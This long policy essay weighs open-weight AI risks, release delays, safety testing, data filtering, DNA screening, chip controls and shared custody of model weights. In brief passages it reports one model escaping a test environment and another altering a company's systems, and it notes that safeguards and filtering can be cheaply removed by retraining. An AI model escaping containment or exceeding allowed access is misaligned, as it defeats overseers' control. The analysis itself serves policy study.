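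Harm from cyberattacks seems to grow gradually. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a burst of critical software flaws that came to light that month, as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Emergency teams were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. He describes more people repairing software, not a panic about open weights, so events fit Alexander's forecast of small disasters better than his forecast of a ban. Biological harm may grow less gradually, because a contagious virus that escapes control keeps spreading.

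The world could survive a wave of hacking, a campaign of anthrax letters, or even the loss of one city. But in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", a single release can kill billions, so there is no smaller disaster to learn from. The poor record of bioterrorists makes a first disaster on that scale unlikely but not impossible, and Alexander's own test would then favor acting early.

The case for waiting is weakest on what happens after the disaster, because a ban would stop new releases but leave every existing copy in use. Suppose a developer publishes a model that makes attacks twice as effective, an attacker takes a year to use it, and the government needs three more months to pass a ban. If new open models continued the trend of doubling this effect every four months, the models already public on the day of the ban would make attacks about 27 times as effective, and the ban could not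 bring the danger back down to the level that prompted it.

Earlier controls applied to physical materials. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation had enormous costs but was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, Congress required laboratories to register their stocks of dangerous agents. Nobody could compile a similar register of everyone who has a copy of an open-weight model.

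A government could still screen DNA orders, repair software and distribute vaccines after a disaster, since none of these requires recalling a model. But as Bostrom points out, these defences take time, so the case for waiting is much stronger for bans than for defences.

Governments can also act on test results before anyone dies. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found the evidence too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the dangers of open weights, compare it with thresholds of concern, and then decide whether to act. This would be quicker than waiting for a disaster, as long as officials set the thresholds beforehand and the test results were clear.

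### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a way to use the time before a capability spreads. She is responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues for keeping dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely. She thinks this would fail because the cost of matching any given capability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where bombs need less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

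She calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the best ones an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the companies that run power and water systems, building the newest AI into defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biology, her list includes screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing medicines that work against many pathogens.

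Toner would lengthen the buffer with limited delays to open release and better forecasts, which would let people start preparing sooner. She admits that her plan might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made already downloaded models much better at hacking.

### Six months on the calendar

Suppose that on 1 January a closed model becomes able to find serious flaws in most software and to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that an open-weight model catches up on 1 July. This six-month lag is close to the one reported for cyber skills in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lag may be shorter for other skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open-weight model only 93 days behind on 3 December.

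| Date | Cyber defence | Biological defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Selected defenders start looking for flaws | Officials start work on DNA screening, masks and medicines |
| 1 March | Software companies publish repairs | DNA suppliers begin to screen more orders |
| 1 July | Users have installed 86 per cent of the repairs | Screening and mask supplies are partly ready, but there is no vaccine |
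| Late November | Users have installed 99 per cent | Regulators approve a first vaccine, if work goes as fast as in 2020 |
| The following April | Mainly abandoned machines remain exposed | The world gives its billionth dose |

The cyber figures assume that users repair a constant share of the unrepaired systems each day and that repairs take 63 days on average, an industry figure that *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also uses. If the open-weight model arrived after only 93 days, on 4 April, 58 per cent of systems would still be exposed.

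Project Glasswing tried this approach by giving selected organisations early access to the Mythos Preview model. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release. But browsers update themselves, while a hospital may have to take a machine out of service to repair it. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, which once took days or weeks and now takes hours. Lawfare adds that AI seems to speed up finding flaws much more than writing repairs.

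The biological dates are based on the COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020, Britain authorised a vaccine on 2 December, and the billionth dose was given the next April. Even at that record pace, a vaccine would arrive almost five months after 1 July. Scientists in 2020 also knew which virus they were fighting. Before an attack they would have to guess, which is a good reason for Toner's interest in broad medicines. But an attacker who downloaded the model on 1 July and needed nine months of laboratory work could not attack until April, while a hacker could start the same day.

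*Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before the public release and before an adversary gets the capability by other means, such as theft. If defenders finish at rate μ a year, the adversary succeeds at rate λ, and the window before release lasts τ years, that chance is μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). If the adversary takes a year on average and the window is six months, defenders who need four months on average have a 65 per cent chance of finishing in time, and those who need three years have a 12 per cent chance.

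Doubling the window to a year would raise the slower defenders' chance to only 18 per cent. Keeping the window at six months but cutting their average time from three years to one would raise it to 32 per cent. For biology, spending on faster defences may therefore achieve more than a longer delay.

### Delaying open release on purpose

A developer can lengthen the buffer by holding back the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* records that OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days.

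Landolt and colleagues used game theory to estimate how long defenders should have a better AI before attackers get it. In their model, giving both sides the same better AI leads to more attacks and hardly helps defenders, who have to test and distribute a repair while an attacker needs only a working exploit. The best delay for Mythos Preview was about 168 days, which cut attacks by about a fifth. These figures are only a rough guide, because a panel of AI personas estimated the AI models' skills and the researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves. When they modeled one software flaw instead of two, the best delay fell to about 84 days.

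Defenders also need a reason to use a head start. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker searching the same software for flaws. In the model, a head start gives the bank time for repairs, but its legal liability for harm determines how hard the bank works on them. Full liability can be too much if the head start is short, because an attacker who expects quick repairs will hurry.

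A fixed delay is predictable, but it may end before the defences are ready. Waiting until they are ready avoids that problem, but somebody has to judge what counts as ready. The AI company Thinking Machines proposes moving from access for vetted defenders to monitored public access and eventually to open weights, but its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* admits that the company has not settled what evidence should justify each step. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories publish capable models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. In return, they would get an exemption from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security.

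People who fear concentrated power also have a reason to object to delay. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for four months while the public had no access to it. Such a gap makes it easier for a small group, or a misaligned AI, to take control unnoticed, and it makes the jump at the eventual release more dangerous. The essay therefore tentatively opposes delaying public access unless companies also slow development and their own use. A developer could address much of this objection by offering the model as a closed service while withholding the weights. But a dissident who could not safely use that service would have to rely on older open models.

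### Who decides

Developers currently decide for themselves, without shared standards, whether and when to release a model's weights, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*. A company's interests may lead it to keep a model closed too long to protect its subscriptions, or to publish too early to undercut a competitor.

Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues that officials should examine open models as well as closed ones. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model, altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of a successor. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* objects that users modify open models so quickly that a test could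 be obsolete within days, and that compulsory testing would turn into licensing. Evaluators can partly answer the first objection by retraining a model to be dangerous before its release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The second is harder to answer, because an agency that can delay a model for safety can also use that power to keep a useful tool from the government's critics.

One way to limit that power would be to make publication the default. For example, a developer could publish after nine months unless the agency identified a specific unfinished defence and persuaded a court to grant a short extension. This would work badly if the defence were a vaccine that needed three more years, because the court would have to keep granting extensions or allow publication before the vaccine was ready.

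No national agency can bind developers abroad. If American companies waited nine months and a Chinese company published an equally capable model after three, the buffer would last three months. Hedlin thinks the two countries would more easily agree on common safety standards if both had frontier open-weight models, because their commitments would then be comparable.

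## Narrow controls and defensive technology instead of total surveillance

Bostrom's Panopticon would watch everybody because nobody knows in advance who will attack. But most attackers depend on a few suppliers. Few companies can train a leading AI model, and most laboratories that want custom-made DNA buy it from specialist firms. A government could check what these suppliers release or sell instead of watching the public, and pay for defences that work no matter who attacks.

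### Release tiers and compulsory tests

*Beyond the Binary* proposes using tests for specific threats to decide how openly a developer may release a model. Government safety institutes would design the tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers could publish most models freely. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares its medical data. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

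Tiered access would keep the strongest models away from casual misusers. But everyone in the restricted tier would have to keep the weights safe, and Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after Meta shared it only with selected researchers. Developers would also need common thresholds for restricting models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an open-weight model that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks are a poor measure of a model's ability to help make such weapons, so DeepSeek's model was not necessarily as dangerous, but the industry had no shared test to determine whether it was.

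Amodei would make tests compulsory. According to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*, he modeled his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires airliners to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Outside auditors would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that such tests should also settle whether open models are riskier than closed ones, so that nobody has to decide in advance.

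A threshold based on computing power spares universities and start-ups, but it can miss small models and modified ones. Gomes notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a closed model's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Auditors therefore need to retrain a model before they judge it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

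A testing authority would have a great deal of power over developers, even though it would learn almost nothing about the public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warn that safety rules could entrench the biggest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. A high threshold reduces this danger, since anyone training at that scale can probably afford an audit. But a government could still fail a model for political reasons, so developers would need to see the results and be able to challenge them in court.

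### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights. A program searched each training document for words on a list drawn from research related to biological threats, and more than 90 per cent of documents passed. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest. In a gentler version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those that looked harmless. This two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

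The filtered models knew much less about the biology behind such threats, but did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tested this safeguard by training the models on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about the filtered topics. The safeguard withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after the initial training.

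Filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it reads later. When O'Brien and his co-authors supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well, so an agent that can search the web may recover much of the filtered information. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the passage. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the passage could simply read the facts in it, but a model might still explain them to a novice or work out why an experiment had failed.

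The safeguard can resist 10,000 steps and still be cheap to reverse. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable text and the skill to retrain a model could reverse it for less than $100 of rented computing, with a single attack costing about $50. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same attack on a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost about $20,000, which Aum Shinrikyo could easily have afforded.

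Specialised biological models seem no harder to restore. Maiwald and his co-authors removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. The largest model became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and stayed about as good with other proteins, but about $80 of retraining restored the lost ability. Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, may not need retraining. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple statistical analysis of Evo 2's internal activity could still predict virulence about as well as a model trained without filtering.

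Newer methods make tampering harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text as a stand-in for dangerous biology, and made the model unlearn some medical text after every 50 steps of training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their model of about a billion weights needed 20 times as much retraining as one that had only been filtered. Their smallest model needed only three times as much, so the method may work even better on larger models. But the attacker still needed only 2.1 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model.

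*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to train a model so that its knowledge of subjects such as virology is held in separate modules. A developer could publish the model without the virology module and give trusted users the complete version, without training two models. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. If removal is also about as easy to undo as filtering, it will stop amateurs but not a group with one good engineer.

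All of these methods let a developer decide what information to exclude from a model. A company could use them to remove information about the Tiananmen Square massacre as well as virology, so it should have to disclose which subjects it has excluded.

### DNA orders, chips and export licences

DNA screening targets a physical step that a biological attacker usually can't skip. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks the customer's identity. If it finds a match, its staff can ask what the DNA is for and refuse the order. The company learns only what laboratories buy, so screening gives it very little power over the public.

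Screening should stop a novice who has only a model's instructions and a credit card, but it can miss disguised sequences. When researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. AI may also help attackers disguise sequences. In 2025 Microsoft scientists reported that protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers improved the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening also does not cover machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory unless the manufacturers build it in.

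Most countries leave screening to the suppliers' discretion, and a careful attacker will look for the one that checks least. A law covering every supplier and every machine would therefore probably achieve more than better software at the companies that already screen.

Chip controls also rely on a small number of suppliers, because governments can require export licences from the few companies that can make the most advanced chips. Amodei argues that without American chips, China cannot build more powerful models than the United States. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a highly competitive open-weight model. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) concludes that controls can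 delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

These views are compatible, and none of them makes chip controls a good defence against misuse. Controls might keep Chinese models six months behind American ones for years. But the danger from a published model depends on what it can do, and next year's second-best model may be more capable than today's best. Chip controls also do little to stop someone from running a downloaded model on chips already in the country.

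Export controls on the models themselves have an even narrower use. Khawam argues in Lawfare that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can restrict weights that a company keeps secret, or a service that runs on the company's computers, but it cannot usefully license the export of a file that anyone can already download.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule did not cover published weights. A company could therefore have avoided the rule by publishing its model's weights, which would have made them available to far more people. The Trump administration dropped the rule before most of it took effect.

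The June 2026 order against Anthropic targeted a hosted service. Lawfare explains that export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to such use. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Foreign customers could turn to GLM-5.2 the day after the order. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the government's retreat partly to such alternatives. But the pressure did have some effect, because Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards before the government lifted the order.

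### The bills in Congress

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

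- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do.

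None of these was law by 4 December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Because nobody can recall published weights, officials would have to judge an open model before its release, probably on inconclusive tests. The MONITOR Act's approval system therefore suits open weights best, but it also gives officials the most power. The Commerce Department, which would house the regulator, cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Keeping state laws in force gives the public some protection against a federal regulator that is too lax, but none against one that blocks a model for bad reasons.

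A law that requires permission to publish may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that this protection covers computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer thinks. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

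The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965 in a case about film censorship. A censor had to decide quickly, ask a court to uphold any ban, and prove that the ban was justified. Similar rules for AI would make publication the default and political abuse much harder. But the novice laboratory trial of 2025 took more than two months and gave an unclear result, so a regulator with a short deadline would often have to rely on written tests.

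### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a different approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wanted people to speed up technologies that protect them without giving anyone control over them, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He divided these technologies into four areas:

1. large-scale physical defence, such as power and communications that keep working in a war or disaster
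2. biological defence, such as cleaner air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines
3. cyber defence, such as secure software and encryption
4. information defence, such as tools that help people to judge disputed claims

Air filtration shows the appeal of defensive technology. In a standard model of airborne infection, a person's risk is 1 − e⁻ᵈ, where d is the dose of infectious particles they breathe in. If d is 1 in an ordinary office, the risk is 63 per cent. Filters that increase the supply of clean air to five times its original level would cut d to 0.2 and the risk to 18 per cent, a reduction of 71 per cent.

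Suppose, for illustration, that each person with a new virus would infect three others, and that 60 per cent of infections happen in buildings that could have these filters. The filters would reduce that number to about 1.7, so the outbreak would still grow. If masks then halved the remaining spread, each person would infect about 0.86 others and the outbreak would die out. People can use filters and masks without knowing which virus an attacker has chosen, and neither collects information about the people it protects.

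Secure software has already had some success. Many serious flaws come from mistakes in how a program handles memory. Some programming languages prevent most of these mistakes, which protects all users, including those who have never heard of the flaws. Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities over about five years, as engineers wrote more new code in such languages.

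Some defensive technology gives its owner control. Satellite internet helped Ukraine keep communicating after Russia's invasion in 2022, but one company ran the network, and its owner, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to enable it near Crimea for an attack. To meet Buterin's standard, a country would need several providers or its own network.

Money is another obstacle. The owner of an office pays for its air filters, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the office whom the workers would otherwise have infected. Governments will probably have to subsidise filters or require them in building codes. Buterin also doubts that defence alone will always be fast enough. In a follow-up from January 2025, he proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to pause industrial-scale computing worldwide for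 a year or two.

### Does wide access favor the defender?

Nvidia's open letter argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, while Amodei thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) agrees with the letter and recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Which argument is stronger depends on the field.

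An AI model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the programmers, who may be able to search the code before anyone else has it. Claude Mythos found flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for decades. Copying a finished patch to a million machines costs almost nothing. Attackers can still have the advantage for a while because many defenders are slow to install patches, but a program has a limited number of flaws and each repair is permanent.

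People can't patch the human body the way they patch software, and a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a patch. The attacker also chooses which virus to release and when. People can reduce this advantage by installing air filters and stockpiling masks beforehand, but they don't need an open-weight virology model to do that.

Wide access to defences therefore differs from wide access to models. Millions of programmers and network administrators might use a strong model to protect their own systems, and some, like Hugging Face in July, need one that no provider can refuse them. Far fewer people design vaccines, and most of them work for institutions that a developer could check. This is a good reason to publish models that are strong at programming more freely than models that are strong at virology. Modular training would make such a compromise practical if researchers could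 make it resist retraining.

### If a major country stays out

Suppose that the United States and Europe adopted all these measures and China refused, or the other way round.

| Measure | What the absent country would change |
|---|---|
| Release tiers, tests and filtering | They would restrain developers at home, but anyone could download an equally capable model from abroad |
| DNA screening | Attackers could order from unscreened suppliers, though customs officers might stop some parcels |
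| Chip controls | They would still work if all the countries that make the chips and the machinery enforced them |
| Air filters, vaccines and secure software | They would still protect whoever used them |

The controls on models would last only as long as developers in the country that did not take part stayed behind. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons because an outbreak would threaten it too.

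China has reasons both to release its best models and to withhold them. Webster notes that its main generative AI regulation commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally. But Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gives weights away to sell related products and services and make other countries dependent. A government with that strategy would lose business if it withheld its best models. DNA screening requires a much smaller sacrifice, because it costs suppliers little and no government benefits from letting strangers order a pandemic virus by post.

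## Shared international custody of the most capable models

Rival countries might do better to hold the most dangerous models jointly than to rely on each other's restraint. Under shared custody, several parties, such as governments, companies or independent institutions, must agree before anyone can move, change or use a model's weights. Supporters hope this would keep the weights away from terrorists without giving one ruler sole control.

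Countries can share four different things:

- The weights: each country holds part of the key to an encrypted file, and none can open it alone.
- Permission to train: a company needs several governments' approval for a very large training run, but keeps the model afterwards.
- Permission to use: members vote on whether a model may design vaccines or plan military operations, even if one member keeps the weights.
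- The benefits: other countries receive money, medicines or cheap access, but have no say in decisions.

A treaty that shared only the benefits could make everyone richer while one government kept complete control. Requiring countries to approve training jointly could slow a race, but it would not restrain a country that already had a model powerful enough to let it dominate the others.

### The plan for atomic energy

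Governments considered a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946. Advisers to the US State Department, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the plants that could make bomb material, wherever they were. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading these plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If a country seized the plants on its territory, everyone else would know it was preparing for war.

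President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days after Baruch's speech on 14 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that over the next six months neither side showed any willingness to change its position.

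On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls worked, and the Soviet Union would discuss controls only after a ban on the weapons. Even a better sequence might not have saved the plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up.

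Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, reviewed this period for lessons and found that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. The ten votes support this finding, but they could not replace the agreement of the one other country racing to build a bomb.

AI would be harder to control through international custody than nuclear material. Models, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A country that seized a data centre could also use the models running there the same day, whereas one that seized a reactor would still have had to turn its output into weapons.

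### Proposals for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, came closest to the 1946 plan. They proposed an international organisation with a legal monopoly on advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud companies block any outside training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for high-impact models. Members would also withhold advanced chips from countries that refused to join.

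MAGIC's scientists would work on computers cut off from the internet, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they leaked secrets. They would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving those safe. *Taking control* (2023) presents the consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. That would depend on who votes and how, but Hausenloy and his co-authors do not propose a voting rule. They also leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

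Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the global satellite communications network. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States reached an interim agreement with its allies in 1964, only two years after Congress passed the necessary law. Under that agreement, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could not fall below 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed a further 12.5 per cent, which required the support of at least some Europeans. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped its share at 40 per cent.

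Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) draws on this history to propose a tentative plan. The project's nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). China could join later as an ordinary member. The project would hire AI companies to train its models, and members would need its approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations.

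The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need the agreement of five other founders to make one.

Others propose a laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its member countries pool their money to build machines that none could easily afford alone, and it publishes its results. Publishing would suit research on AI safety, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of custody. CERN also has no power to stop anyone else from doing physics, so a similar laboratory for AI would leave companies free to train whatever they liked.

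| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | CERN-style laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries | Nine founders, with others able to buy in | Countries that help pay for it |
| Voting | Not specified | By investment, with extra consent for major decisions | At CERN, one vote per country |
| Powers | Only legal developer of advanced AI | Can refuse permission for other large training runs | Runs its own research |
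| Location | One neutral site, such as Singapore | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding countries | A shared site (CERN's is near Geneva) |

A looser approach would leave development to companies and encourage investors in many countries to buy shares in them. This would spread the profits, but foreign shareholders could not have stopped the US government from cutting off Anthropic's customers in June.

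Forethought's plan gives the United States so much power because its first aim is a deal the American government might accept. The allies would share the cost and supply talent and chips. They could also threaten to withhold equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought thinks American leaders would concede much more to get cooperation if they expected AI progress to accelerate suddenly, but that they probably won't expect this.

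The plan postpones a permanent settlement until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members made a similar bargain, and the American share of the votes fell when they renegotiated. But everyone had expected America's technological lead to shrink. The United States would have little reason to accept a smaller share of the votes if AGI made it far stronger than its partners.

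### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Talks between the United States and China are nowhere near shared custody. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

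Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

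Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. But in the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

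Shared custody would require each government to let the other block the use of its best models. A channel for sharing incident reports would require much less, but it could help prepare for custody, since officials who find each other's reports reliable might later trust each other's inspectors.

### Splitting the key

A developer can encrypt a model's weights and split the key among n custodians so that any t of them can together decrypt the weights. A smaller group learns nothing about the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

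It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7, and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The developer chooses a random parabola that equals 7 when x is 0, such as f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x². Each custodian receives one of its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can then recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7, and a similar calculation works for any other three. Two custodians can't recover it, because parabolas through their two points can have any value at 0. Real systems use enormous keys and a form of arithmetic in which two custodians' values reveal nothing about the key.

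Now suppose that each of the five custodians has a 10 per cent chance of capture, whether through bribery, threats or a coup. If one custodian held the whole key, a would-be tyrant would get the weights in 10 per cent of cases. If the tyrant has to capture at least three of the five, the chance is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9 per cent.

Custodians can also block legitimate requests. The last column of the table assumes that each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing one.

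| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that a tyrant gets the weights | Chance that custodians block a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

The best rule depends on what the model is for. Custodians can require four keys and tolerate the refusals if they unlock the model once a year for a particular research project, but not if hospitals depend on it every day.

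Forethought would require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, if this proved technically feasible. With nine founders and the same chances as before, a tyrant would succeed about once in 16,000 cases, and the founders would block about 9 per cent of legitimate requests.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

These figures assume that custodians fail independently, but one government might pressure several at once. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such a campaign, during which each custodian has a 60 per cent chance of giving in. Custodians are slightly safer the rest of the time, so each one's overall risk is still 10 per cent. Three-of-five control then fails about 3.8 per cent of the time, more than four times the original figure.

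The founding countries in Forethought's proposal are far from independent of one another. The United States and its Five Eyes partners would hold five of the six keys needed, so the United States might have to persuade only one government outside that group. Choosing custodians with different allies and funding sources would make it harder to gather enough keys for misuse, but those custodians would probably also disagree more often about legitimate requests.

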